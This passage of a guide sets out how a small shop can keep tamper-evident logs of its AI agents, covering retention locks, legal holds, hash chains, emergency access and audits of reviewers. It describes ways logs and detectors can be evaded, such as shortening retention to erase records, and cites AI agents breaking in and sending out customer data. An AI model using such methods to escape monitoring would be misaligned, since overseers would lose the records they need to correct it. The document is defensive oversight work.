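Either retention mode would have blocked Sharp's change, as long as he lacked the bypass permission, because a one-day expiry rule cannot remove a version that is still locked. An ordinary delete request adds a marker that hides the file but leaves the locked version in place. But the default lock period applies only to files that arrive after it is set, so someone who can edit it can reduce the lock on future transcripts to one day without changing the lock on existing ones.

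Splunk's delete role lets a user run the delete command, which hides events from all future searches but leaves them on the disk. The role doesn't control retention, which is a separate setting. By default, Splunk discards data that is past its retention limit, so an administrator without the delete role can still delete logs as Sharp did, by shortening that limit.

Compliance mode is the better choice for the outside copy, but its lock can't be shortened once set. If Femi types ten years instead of one, the shop will have to store those transcripts for ten years, and Amazon's support staff can't change that. The shop should first test the settings on invented transcripts with a one-day lock. It also has to control who can close the account. In a company with several AWS accounts, whoever runs the central one can usually close the others, so the outside copy should be in an account with a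 different owner.

### Requiring two people for every deletion

Governance mode is more practical for the shop's working copy, because somebody may have to remove a record early. One person with Amazon's bypass permission can do this alone, but the shop can require a second person by leaving the permission unassigned until it is needed. When Oskar needs it, Ruth grants it for an hour and Greta approves the grant, under the existing rule for all access grants.

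NIST's enhancement on dual authorisation applies to moving audit information as well as deleting it. Moving matters because a transcript can lose its protection by going into a folder with a shorter retention period. The shop should require two people for every action that has the same result as deletion:

- shortening a retention period, including the default for new records
- moving records to storage with weaker protection
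- destroying or replacing an encryption key
- redirecting the recorder to another destination
- closing an account that holds records, or letting its payments lapse

Lengthening a retention period needs only one person's approval, because a colleague can reverse it later (except in compliance mode). The delay from requiring two signatures for deletions matters little, because few deletions are urgent and routine ones can wait for a weekly batch.

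### Legal holds and case files

A *legal hold* is an order to keep particular records past their normal deletion date. A company needs one when it expects a lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry or an internal investigation that will continue past that date. When the investigator opens a case about Marta's session, the software should put a hold on the transcript, the flag, the database's login records and the log of who has read them.

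An order to preserve records does not by itself prevent their loss. Onna's *Not Meeting the Duty to Preserve Can Be the Intent to Deprive*, a software vendor's article, describes a US case involving Stratics Networks in which call recordings were stored in an AWS account that was at risk of deletion. The defendants received at least seven warnings over a year. The recordings disappeared nearly two years after the lawsuit began, without anyone having to break in or delete them manually, and the defendants waited a week before telling the other side. A named person should therefore check every held record each month by opening it, and warnings from the storage supplier should go to more than one mailbox.

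Any investigator may place a hold alone, because keeping a record too long is usually reversible. Removing a hold should take two people, including someone who does not work on the case. The shop should also review each hold every six months, because otherwise a cautious investigator will keep everything forever. The list of holds should use the codes from the case files, so that an engineer who sees it doesn't learn who is under investigation.

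The investigator's notes need protection too, so the software should save each entry when the investigator signs it and add corrections below it without replacing the original. For evidence, NIST describes a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who handled an item, when they collected or transferred it, and why. A printout that an administrator brings to a meeting has no such record and may be false if the administrator is the culprit.

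Ubiquiti understandably chose Sharp as an investigator, because he was responsible for the security of its cloud systems and knew them well. It is safer to let such a person answer questions while somebody else collects the logs from the outside account. Nobody who could have used the login involved should have access to the case file until the investigator has established whose it was.

### Noticing that logs have stopped or disappeared

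The account that receives the records should send an alert when they stop arriving, because a recorder that someone has switched off cannot send one. Agents may be idle at night, so a gap in the records does not always mean that the recorder is off. The recorder can therefore send a short message every minute, even when it has nothing to record, and the receiving account can notify Greta and the outside firm if ten minutes pass without one.

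Numbering records consecutively helps reveal smaller gaps. If record 4,119 follows record 4,117, one is missing. Numbering also reveals records lost when two programs write at once, provided the software assigns each number before writing the record.

Neither check would have detected what Sharp did, because the logs kept arriving and were deleted a day later. The receiving account should therefore also check that older records still exist. Each morning, a simple program can confirm that it can still open yesterday's records, last month's and the oldest ones the schedule requires.

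### How a hash chain reveals a change

Checking that a record still exists does not show that it is unaltered. To detect changes, software can use a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one.

Suppose the log of Marta's session has three records:

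r₁: 14:08, agent opens the configuration file
r₂: 14:10, agent logs in to the customer database
r₃: 14:16, agent sends its summary

A *hash chain* links them by including each fingerprint in the calculation of the next. With H for the hash function and ‖ again for joining two texts, the software computes

h₁ = H(r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃).

It then sends h₃ to the outside account. If somebody later changes r₂ to "agent runs the tests", h₂ changes, and so does h₃. Removing r₂ also changes the final fingerprint. Anyone with the three records can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the h₃ in the outside account.

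The outside copy of h₃ is essential because a person who controls the log can change r₂ and recompute every fingerprint after it, producing a new chain with no visible fault. The software also has to send fingerprints often. If the last one it sent was h₂, somebody could delete r₃ or replace it, and the comparison would still succeed.

CloudTrail has an optional feature of this kind. Every hour, it writes a signed list of the fingerprints of that hour's log files and links it to the previous list. But it puts the lists in the same storage area as the logs, so a one-day expiry rule on the whole area would delete both. Customers who rely on the feature should copy the lists elsewhere.

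### Why a hash tree is quicker to check

A chain is slow to check when the log is long, because proving that r₁ belongs to a log of a million records requires repeating the calculation for every record after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a tree.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents software of this type, gives an example with four records. The software computes a fingerprint for each record, then one for the first pair and one for the second pair, and finally one for the two pairs together. This last fingerprint, called the tree head, depends on all four records. To check record 2, a person needs only that record, the fingerprint of record 1 and the combined fingerprint of records 3 and 4. Three short calculations then lead to the head: the fingerprint of record 2, that of the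 first pair, and the head itself.

Each doubling of the log adds one more fingerprint to the check, so a log of a million records needs about 20. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison, proving that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain and takes 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their prototype handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 checks a second on the hardware of the time.

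The log keeper can also use the tree to prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Crosby and Wallach require both proofs because they assume that the log keeper may be dishonest. A log keeper who showed one version to the auditor and another to the investigator would fail the second proof as soon as the auditor and investigator compared tree heads.

The shop has few enough sessions that a laptop could recheck a whole chain in seconds, so it doesn't need a tree for speed, but it might want one for privacy. An outside auditor can check Marta's transcript against the tree head without seeing any other transcript, because the rest of the proof consists of fingerprints.

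Neither structure prevents tampering. Someone with enough access can still erase the entire log, and the fingerprints will show only that it is gone. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that makes logs "tamper-proof" by tying every agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, and even then someone has to check the log against the fingerprints to detect a change. Crosby and Wallach stress the importance of these audits and promise protection only for events recorded before the log keeper became dishonest.

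A chain also cannot show an event that was never logged. If an employee's agent runs where nobody has switched logging on, the chain for that day will still pass verification. To find such gaps, somebody has to compare the log with a count from another source. The customer database keeps its own list of logins, and the model supplier bills the shop for every request. If the bill shows 9,000 requests and the transcripts account for 8,200, someone should find out which agents made the other 800.

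### How long the law requires and allows

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The Act also requires both the provider of such a system and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

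An agent that screens job applicants would be on the Act's list of high-risk systems, but a coding agent that repairs refund emails is unlikely to be. The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so a company that uses its agent monitor to appraise staff may bring the monitor itself under the Act.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators in several jurisdictions converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did. This fairly describes the direction of regulation, but Article 12 does not mention tampering, so a company could satisfy its wording with a log that any administrator can edit.

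The Act also requires a provider to investigate a serious incident, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Before repairing the agent, engineers should save the model version, the standing instructions, the permissions, any stored memory and the detector settings. Pausing the agent while they do this is usually the safest way to stop further harm.

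PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, sets a longer minimum. It requires businesses that handle cards to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. It also forbids them to store a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even if the code is encrypted. If an agent reads such a code in a customer's email, the business must therefore redact it from the transcript before the transcript reaches locked storage.

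The GDPR, by contrast, can require a company to delete records. It limits how long a company may keep personal data and lets people ask for erasure, and the company must normally answer within a month. The right has exceptions, including where the law requires the company to keep the data or where it needs the data for legal claims, but the chance that the data might be useful one day is not enough. If one of the forty customers asks for erasure while the case is open, the shop can probably keep the data it needs for the case.

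Encryption offers a way to erase customer data held in append-only storage. The software encrypts each session's customer data with a separate key, stores the encrypted data under a retention lock, and keeps the key elsewhere. To erase the data, two people destroy the key. The encrypted data stays, unreadable, until its lock expires. The law is not settled everywhere on whether this counts as erasure, so the shop should get legal advice and keep the locks short. The log should also contain a fingerprint of the encrypted data, not of the original, because a fingerprint of the original would be as easy to match to a name as a code made without a key.

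### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a deletion schedule immediately. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them, including chats that users had deleted for privacy and chats unrelated to newspapers.

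The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. A covered business that had promised its own customers deletion after 30 days might have been unable to keep that promise. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the education version.

OpenAI said it stored the data separately under legal hold, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. The publishers did not get automatic access. This is a sensible model for any large hold, because engineers who could read ordinary logs before the hold had no need to read the preserved data.

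OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the court approved an agreement between the parties. OpenAI still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside. In a separate dispute, the court ordered it to give the publishers' side 20 million conversations from records it had kept before the preservation order, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld this in January 2026. If transcripts are kept for years, a court may one day let an opponent's lawyers read some of them.

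The publishers had a legitimate interest too, since deleted outputs might have contained copies of their articles and nobody could have recovered them later. A narrower order, such as one covering a random sample, might have served that interest with less harm to users. Organisations that label records by agent, customer and type of data from the start can more easily propose a narrow order. If the software cannot separate the relevant records, a judge may well order the company to keep them all.

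### A sample retention schedule

The periods below are a judgement of what would suit the shop, which takes card payments and has customers in the EU. Each period starts when the software creates the record, unless the table gives another date.

| Record | Kept for | Protection | Reason for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | 12 months | Compliance mode, in the outside account | A repaired detector can search a year of sessions |
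| Customer data inside transcripts | 90 days | Encrypted with a separate key for each session | Most investigations that need the rows will have started by then |
| Flags, verdicts and dismissals | 2 years | Compliance mode | Reviewers can see repeated alerts and reopen old ones |
| Case files, with the evidence attached | 3 years after the case closes | Legal hold while open, governance mode afterwards | Employees, customers or regulators may dispute the outcome |
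| Access logs: who read, changed, granted or deleted anything | 5 years | Compliance mode | They should outlast nearly all the records they describe |

Keeping transcripts for six months would meet the AI Act's minimum, but experience suggests that this is too short. Staff found the fourth break-in by one of Anthropic's models seven months after it happened. An organization that deleted transcripts after six months would have had none from the incident left to search.

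The shop keeps customer data for a much shorter period because the rest of the transcript is still useful without it. After 90 days, an investigator could still see that the agent had logged in with a password nobody gave it and retrieved forty rows, but could no longer see the names. If somebody found the incident in the fifth month, the shop might be unable to tell which customers to notify. Keeping only the customer numbers for the full 12 months would reduce this problem but give customers somewhat less privacy.

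Keeping access logs for five years needs a written justification because the logs show what each employee did at work, even though they contain little of what the AI agents saw. One reason to keep them that long is that misuse of access can come to light very late, as it did with Robert Hanssen at the FBI. An organization with no sensitive cases could reasonably keep them for three years.

### Deleting records so that a trace remains

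Anyone who checks afterwards should be able to tell lawful deletion from tampering. Suppose that in the second week of December, the transcripts from the first week of the previous December reach their deletion date. The software lists all 812, then takes off the list the six that are on hold or belong to an open case. Oskar checks the list of holds himself and proposes deleting the other 806, and Greta approves that exact list.

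The software then waits seven days. It notifies the investigator, the auditor and the outside firm, any of whom can stop a record from being deleted by placing a hold. The notice gives session numbers and codes instead of names, which would reveal who had been using which agent.

When the week is over, the software deletes the transcripts from the working copy and the backups. The outside firm deletes its own copy, whose lock has expired by now, after comparing the list with the schedule. The firm should refuse any session that is not yet due, whoever asks. Once both have finished, the software writes a deletion record to append-only storage:

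| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Records deleted | 806 transcripts, with a list of their session numbers and fingerprints |
| Rule | Raw transcripts, 12 months |
| Left in place | 6, on hold |
| Proposed and approved by | Oskar and Greta, with dates |
| Waiting period | 7 days, no objections |
| Copies removed | Working copy, backups, outside account |

If the hash chain joins the fingerprints of the records instead of their full text, the shop can delete a transcript, keep its fingerprint and still recompute the chain in later checks. An auditor who finds a transcript missing looks for its number in the deletion records, which shows that two people approved the deletion under a known rule, and opens a case if the number isn't there. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree for a stricter version of this, in which a log keeper can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that no others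 were deleted.

Early deletion follows the same steps but has a different reason. If a customer asks for erasure, the person responsible for customer data confirms the customer's identity and checks the exceptions. Oskar and Greta then destroy the keys for the relevant sessions. A single key may cover forty customers, so destroying it would also lose the other thirty-nine customers' rows unless the shop uses a separate key for each customer. The deletion record should contain a request number instead of the customer's name, because the record goes in the log that the shop keeps longest.

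## Arranging emergency elevation before an incident

If an agent starts sending out customer data overnight, someone has to act within minutes, and the person on call may not have the access to do so. *Emergency elevation* is temporary extra access that people take during an incident under rules agreed on beforehand. Engineers and hospitals often call it break-glass access, after fire alarms kept behind glass.

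A company with rules for emergency elevation can remove most of the permanent administrator rights it would otherwise be tempted to give everyone on call in case of an incident. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

### Three needs and how many approvers

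Suppose Ines is on call when an alert arrives at 02:40. An agent that answers customers' emails is sending order data to an address nobody recognises. She may need to stop the agent and read its unredacted transcript to find out whose data it sent. On another night, the detector may be causing the damage, and someone will need to turn it off.

| Emergency power | Approvers besides the person asking | Main reason |
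|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent or cancel its credentials | None | Colleagues can restart it in the morning |
| Read the unredacted transcripts in one case | One | Nobody can undo the reading, but it exposes only that case |
| Turn off a detector or change what it flags | Two | It affects every agent the detector reads |

Stopping an agent should need no approval because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. If Ines is wrong, some customers wait until morning for a reply. Making her wait for Greta to wake up would let the agent keep sending even when Ines is right. Software can also be allowed to stop an agent without approval. For example, Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to have a monitor end any run that goes beyond the agreed scope.

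The stop button should pause the agent and preserve its memory, since wiping the session would destroy evidence. It should also pause every agent that the first one started. It must not work on the monitoring model, or anyone could disable a detector without an approver by stopping the model behind it. A few agents are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as one that controls the temperature of a cold store, so the shop should list them beforehand with a safe way to take over from each. Restarting a stopped agent needs one approver.

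Once the agent has stopped, reading its transcript is less urgent. The shop must find out whose data left, and under the GDPR it may have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, but it can spare ten minutes to find an approver. Anthropic's February report describes a similar rule under which a second employee must approve each request for access to the company's most sensitive resources, including model weights. Once her request is approved, Ines can read the transcripts for this case without staged disclosure, while all other cases stay redacted.

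Femi can already restore a faulty detector's previous version or turn off only its blocking without asking anyone. Anything further needs two approvers. For example, if a detector read so many transcripts at once that the shop's website stopped responding, Femi would have to turn the detector off completely. Nothing would then flag the conduct it looks for, but the recorder would keep running, and a repaired detector could read the missed sessions later.

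### From request to review

The shop names in advance who may request each power and who may approve it. Ruth and Greta set up the emergency roles during the day, under the usual rule for granting access, so the software can activate a role at night without waking Ruth.

In her request, Ines has to give a case number, list the transcripts she wants and explain in a sentence why she needs them. The case number matters more than the explanation because software can check it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's practice, describes how the company attaches a ticket or case number to sensitive access. When a support worker views a customer's payment details, a program can check that the customer opened that case. The shop's software can likewise refuse Ines any transcript outside the case she named.

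Greta sees on her screen exactly what Ines is requesting, which is two hours of access to three transcripts with customer data for case 118. She confirms the request with her physical security key, so she has to take the key home. Barrett and colleagues prefer approving narrow actions like this one to approving someone's membership in a powerful group, because the approver knows much better what she is allowing.

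Greta must also be able to refuse a request. An engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk, and Barrett and colleagues consider a second approval of little value where nobody can say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. The shop could let Greta approve a request and privately ask the auditor to review it in the morning. That won't help if the request is plainly improper, but it gives her an option when the owner is shouting at her over the phone.

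After approval, the software issues a permission with built-in limits. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes doing this for health records with a signed token that specifies which data the holder may see and for how long. The system that holds the records enforces both limits, so nobody has to remember to remove the access. When Ines's two hours are up, the software should also close any transcript she still has open. A renewal needs a new approval.

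As soon as her access starts, the software notifies the auditor and the outside firm that keeps the second copy of the records. Neither belongs to the response team. The notice lists her name, the power she was granted, the case number and the end time, but nothing from the transcript. Either recipient can end the access early but not extend it.

The software also records the whole session, but the record's usefulness depends on the kind of access. Barrett and colleagues warn that a log entry for opening a general command line does not show what the person did there, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions. Even a complete recording can be hard to read. Ines should therefore get a viewer that opens only the transcripts in her case and logs each one she opens, rather than a login to the storage system.

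By the end of the next working day, the auditor compares that log with the case. In its guidance on emergency accounts, Microsoft tells reviewers to decide whether each use was a planned drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then check that the person's actions matched the purpose. At Google, teams often review emergency access at a weekly meeting, where colleagues may notice that someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. The shop can do both, since a colleague knows the work better and an auditor has less reason to be lenient. Barrett and colleagues add that an outside auditor can also face some pressure to be lenient, because it may want the company to hire it again.

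Emergency elevation must never let people delete records or approve their own requests, whether directly or through another account or an agent. It is hard to think of an incident that requires deleting records. If a transcript contains a live password, the shop can replace the password and block access to the transcript. If storage is full, it can buy more or pause the agents. Someone who urgently wants to delete a record during an incident is more likely to be hiding something than solving a problem. Elevated access must also not let anyone edit the list of approvers, the end time or the list of people who receive notices, because they could then weaken the checks on their own access.

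These rules shorten the time in which someone can misuse access, but the organization still has to trust the people on the list. Anthropic, for example, does not claim to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes employees who can only request time-limited access to systems that process model weights.

### What a second approver costs

Suppose the shop has four approvers, and each is reachable within ten minutes with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A request that needs one approver fails only if all four are unreachable:

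0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 0.8%.

A request that needs two also fails if exactly one of the four answers, which can happen in four ways:

0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0837, or 8.4%.

If the shop made one request a month, it would fail to get approval in time about once every ten years under the first rule and once a year under the second.

For n approvers who each answer with probability p, the two formulas become (1 − p)ⁿ and (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. In the table, p stays at 0.7.

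| People on the rota | Failures if one must approve | Failures if two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 0.1% |

Two approvals from a rota of six are almost as easy to get as one from a rota of four, so requiring a second approver means adding roughly two people to the rota. The shop has to count only the people who can approve that particular request. If Greta is one of the four and needs access herself, three approvers remain, and a request that needs two of them fails more than a fifth of the time.

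The value of a second approver depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. Suppose five in 100 requests are improper, and each approver wrongly accepts one improper request in ten, independently of the other. Out of 100 requests, one approver then lets through 0.5 improper ones on average, and two let through 0.05. But with a rota of four, the second approver also delays about seven more legitimate requests. Adding one is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong approval does at least about 16 times as much harm as a delay. Turning off a detector may well meet that test, because the shop can stop the affected agents while it waits, and a wrong approval leaves every agent without that detector. Reading one case probably doesn't meet it. The five in 100 is a guess, and a company with reason to fear its insiders should use a higher number.

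The second approval can also come after access is granted. Suppose Femi can turn the detector off with one approval, but the software turns it back on after an hour unless a second person agrees. The initial request then fails only 0.8% of the time. If each of the four approvers has a 90% chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance that fewer than two answer in time is only 0.4%. This works for detectors because the transcripts from that hour are kept, and a detector can be run on them afterwards. It would not work for access to customers' data, because the person given access could have read everything before the second approver refused.

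These results depend heavily on how likely each person is to answer the phone. If that probability falls to 0.4 in the middle of the night, a request to a rota of four fails 13% of the time when one person must approve it and 48% of the time when two must. Paying three people to keep their phones on may help more than adding volunteers. If each of the three answers with probability 0.95, a request that needs two approvals fails 0.7% of the time.

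The weaker assumption is that approvers are unreachable independently of one another. If the phone service is down one night in fifty, the failure rate cannot fall below 2%, however many approvers are on the rota. The approvers might also all be at the same event or, worse, the incident itself might cut them off.

### When the incident takes the tools with it

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Facebook's parent company, Meta. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. The company had a tool that checked such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, according to *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM. The servers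 that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew their own addresses.

Employees then couldn't log in to the company's internal tools, and engineers couldn't get into the data centres to fix the fault. Facebook's *out-of-band* network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was also down, according to the company's account as quoted in *FB Outage AAR I*, a message on a mailing list about outages. Fred Cohen, a security researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM, objected that "no single act should have this level of consequence". That is a fair criticism of the original command, but the outage also lasted as long as it did partly because the emergency routes failed at the same time as the main network.

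The shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If Ines's request, Greta's approval and the chat they use all depend on one company login, a fault in that login stops all three. An agent with access to the login settings could cause such a fault by accident. The shop therefore needs a second way to stop its agents that doesn't depend on that login, such as a separate account at the model supplier that can cancel the shop's keys. It also needs phone numbers on paper in case the chat is down.

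For the rest, it needs *emergency accounts*, administrator accounts that nobody uses in normal work. Microsoft recommends at least two. They should use a different sign-in method from the ordinary administrator accounts and should not depend on any employee's phone. Their credentials belong in fireproof safes in separate places. Every sign-in should alert the other administrators. At least every 90 days, and whenever the team changes, staff should check that the accounts still work.

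The controls recommended for the shop could lead to one of the situations Microsoft describes. If a company makes all its top administrator roles temporary and requires approval to activate them, it will be locked out when the last approver leaves, because nobody can activate the role needed to appoint a new one. To prevent this, Microsoft recommends giving the emergency accounts their powers permanently and exempting them from any access policy that could block them.

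The two emergency accounts are the most dangerous ones the shop has. The shop can reduce the danger by having one person keep an account's security key and another know the key's PIN, with a different pair of people for the second account. Neither account should have any control over the outside copy of the records, so that even a thief who opens a safe cannot erase the evidence of what happened next.

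Shared accounts also hide who used them, because the log shows only a name like "emergency account 1". A signed sheet in the safe is a poor substitute for a log that names the user. Microsoft allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which it says promotes accountability and lets them work from elsewhere. A company with two administrators can manage that easily, but a larger one has more accounts to guard and test.

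Google has a different arrangement for when its access system wrongly refuses everyone. Barrett and colleagues describe "panic rooms", which are specific locations with extra physical security where a small group of engineers can bypass the system and repair it. Given the Facebook outage, any organization copying this arrangement should check that the doors to these rooms open when the network is down.

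### How Norwegian hospitals made the exception routine

Hospitals have long experience with emergency access to sensitive records. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and others that hold electronic patient records to have a procedure for getting the records they need in an emergency. It also requires them to give each user a unique identifier, which is a reason to avoid shared accounts. The rule does not specify how many people must approve emergency access or when that access must end.

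The usual design for emergency access needs no approver. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* summarises it, a clinician overrides the normal controls and must give a reason, and the system automatically logs the override for later review. This is reasonable where a refusal could kill a patient, but Ines can pause an agent while waiting for a colleague's approval.

With no approver, the later review is the only safeguard against misuse. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system in Norway and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and the recorded reasons were so uninformative.

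*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives Røstad's figures for eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. The records system allowed two kinds of exception to its normal access rules: one for emergencies, and a general one for legitimate but unforeseen work that the rules didn't cover, such as a doctor helping with a patient from another department. Staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or for 17% of all views of patient records, and emergency access 67 times.

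Reviewing the 54,096 uses at one minute each would take about 900 hours, or more than five people working full time. Reviewing the 67 emergencies at ten minutes each would take 11 hours. If a hospital had put both into one category, the emergencies would have been hard to find among the routine uses.

Other Norwegian figures are consistent with this. Hystad reports that at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of the documents staff opened, and that a third of the exception's heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a 2021 review, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so.

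The log doesn't show whether any of the staff were snooping, because a snooper's access would have looked exactly the same as legitimate access. Most of them were probably treating patients whom the access rules had assigned to somebody else.

The obvious remedy for frequent exceptions is to add them to the normal rules, and Røstad and Edsberg found that the reasons recorded in the log, when informative, were a good starting point for this. But this can widen access too much. At Sørlandet hospital, staff complained that using exceptions so often was cumbersome, which helped lead the hospital to give them wider ordinary access than it had first wanted. The shop should grant a narrow new permission for each recurring need, instead of a broad one to stop complaints.

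Strict review can also deter people who have a good reason to look. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would log their access. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of being logged had stopped them in this way. Ines should know beforehand that an honest mistake in an emergency will not count against her. The auditor should first ask what the shop could change so that she wouldn't need the access next time.

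### Four signs that the arrangement is failing

Frequent use is the easiest sign to measure. If people take emergency access twice in a month for the same purpose, the organization has a routine task that lacks a proper permission. Barrett and colleagues interpret repeated emergency access the same way. A year without any requests is ambiguous, because the year may have been quiet or staff may have been borrowing a colleague's password because it was quicker.

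Vague reasons are the second sign. "Troubleshooting" and "urgent" would fit any request, and so would the first item on a drop-down list. The auditor can count how often each reason occurs. If one option accounts for most of the requests, people are probably clicking it without reading. Longer explanations would be just as vague, so the shop should rely on the case number and on what the person opened.

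Emergency access can also continue after the emergency ends. Someone renews it at six in the morning to finish a report, renews it again at eight, and by the following week is using it for routine work. Every morning, the software should list anyone whose emergency access has passed its end time or has been renewed more than once. The list should normally be empty. Permanent emergency accounts will never appear on it, so the auditor has to check their sign-ins separately.

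The last warning sign is an emergency account with no recent successful sign-in. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company which doesn't test its accounts may learn during a crisis that the credentials have expired. It also advises exempting at least one account from multi-factor sign-in, but Microsoft's main guidance now treats multi-factor sign-in as mandatory for these accounts too, so an account set up correctly under the older advice might no longer open. Regular drills should include an actual administrative task as well as signing in, because the account may have lost the permissions it needs.

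### A plan for an agent incident at night

The shop can fit its plan on one page. Everyone on call keeps a printed copy at home, with the phone numbers on the back, because the incident may take down the system that stores the electronic copy. The times in the plan are estimates of what a small team can manage.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 minutes of seeing the alert | Ines, on call | Stop the agent and every agent it started, and cancel their credentials. If in doubt, stop them. If the button fails, cancel the shop's keys at the model supplier. |
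| Within 10 minutes | Ines | Open a case and put a hold on its records. Check that the recorder is still sending to the outside account. |
| Within 20 minutes | Ines and one approver | If the coded extract doesn't show whose data left, request the unredacted transcripts for this case. Call all four approvers at once. Access ends after two hours. |
| If no approver answers | Ines | Leave the agent stopped, keep calling every 15 minutes, and work from the extract. |
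| If a detector is causing the harm | Femi | Restore the previous version or turn off its blocking. To turn it off completely, get one approval first and a second within the hour. |
| If the company login is down | The two people who hold the key and the PIN | Use an emergency account to restore the login, and for nothing else. Telephone the outside firm before signing in. |
| Before going back to bed | Ines | Replace any password the agent exposed, give up the extra access, and write down what she did and what she doesn't know. |
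| By 09:00 | Greta and the owner | Decide whether to restart the agent, and whether the shop must notify customers or the regulator. |
| By the end of the next working day | The auditor | Compare the session record with the case, and report to the owner and the outside firm. |
| At no time | Anyone | Delete or move records, approve their own request, or change the list of approvers. |

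## Checking the reviewers and testing the controls

After an emergency, the auditor compares the transcripts Ines opened with the case she named. She opens far more transcripts on ordinary days, so the shop needs to check those routinely too. It also needs to test its own rules now and then by trying to break them, because a setting that looks right on the screen may not stop anybody.

### Who opened which transcript

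Each time someone opens a session, the program that displays transcripts should log who opened it, when, for how long, with which redactions, and under which alert or case number. It should also log searches and exports, since search results can reveal a good deal before anyone opens a session.

A second program then checks whether each opening had a reason. An opening matches if the transcript belongs to an alert or case that the software had assigned to that reader at the time. Greta's samples for a filter change and the second reader's sample of dismissals need numbers too, or their openings will clutter the unmatched list.

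If the shop's log has 900 openings in November and the program matches 870, the auditor can look into all of the other 30. A large company with 3,000 unmatched openings should first check whether its matching rule is wrong, and then draw a random sample of about 300, as with suppressed flags. A random sample is likely to miss one person who looked up one former partner, so the auditor should also check the readers with the most unmatched openings and anyone who keeps returning to the same colleague's sessions.

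Openings that match a case are still worth sampling, though in smaller numbers, because a reviewer can open a case as a pretext. A case that starts two minutes before the reading and closes ten minutes later without notes is worth asking about. The log won't record some misuse, such as photographing the screen.

In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the National Security Agency's inspector general, George Ellard, described twelve confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. On his first day of access, one member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A review of the logs found the searches four days later. A civilian employee listened to foreign women's phone calls between 1998 and 2003, and the agency found out only after one of the women told another government employee that she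 suspected it. Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for such a large agency, but it includes only misuse that was discovered.

The auditor should report the results to the shop's owner and not to Ines's manager, who may prefer not to find a problem in the team. If the unexplained openings are the manager's, the auditor should report them to the outside recipients who handle alerts about executives. The auditor reads transcripts too, so the outside firm should compare the transcripts the auditor opened with the sample the auditor was supposed to read.

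### The permission audit, step by step

Every three months, and after any reorganisation, the auditor should check what people can actually do.

1. **Export the permissions from every system involved.** These include the review tool, the code repository, the cloud storage, the backups and the staff directory. The auditor uses a read-only account to take the list from each system directly, because Ruth's spreadsheet shows only what she meant to grant.
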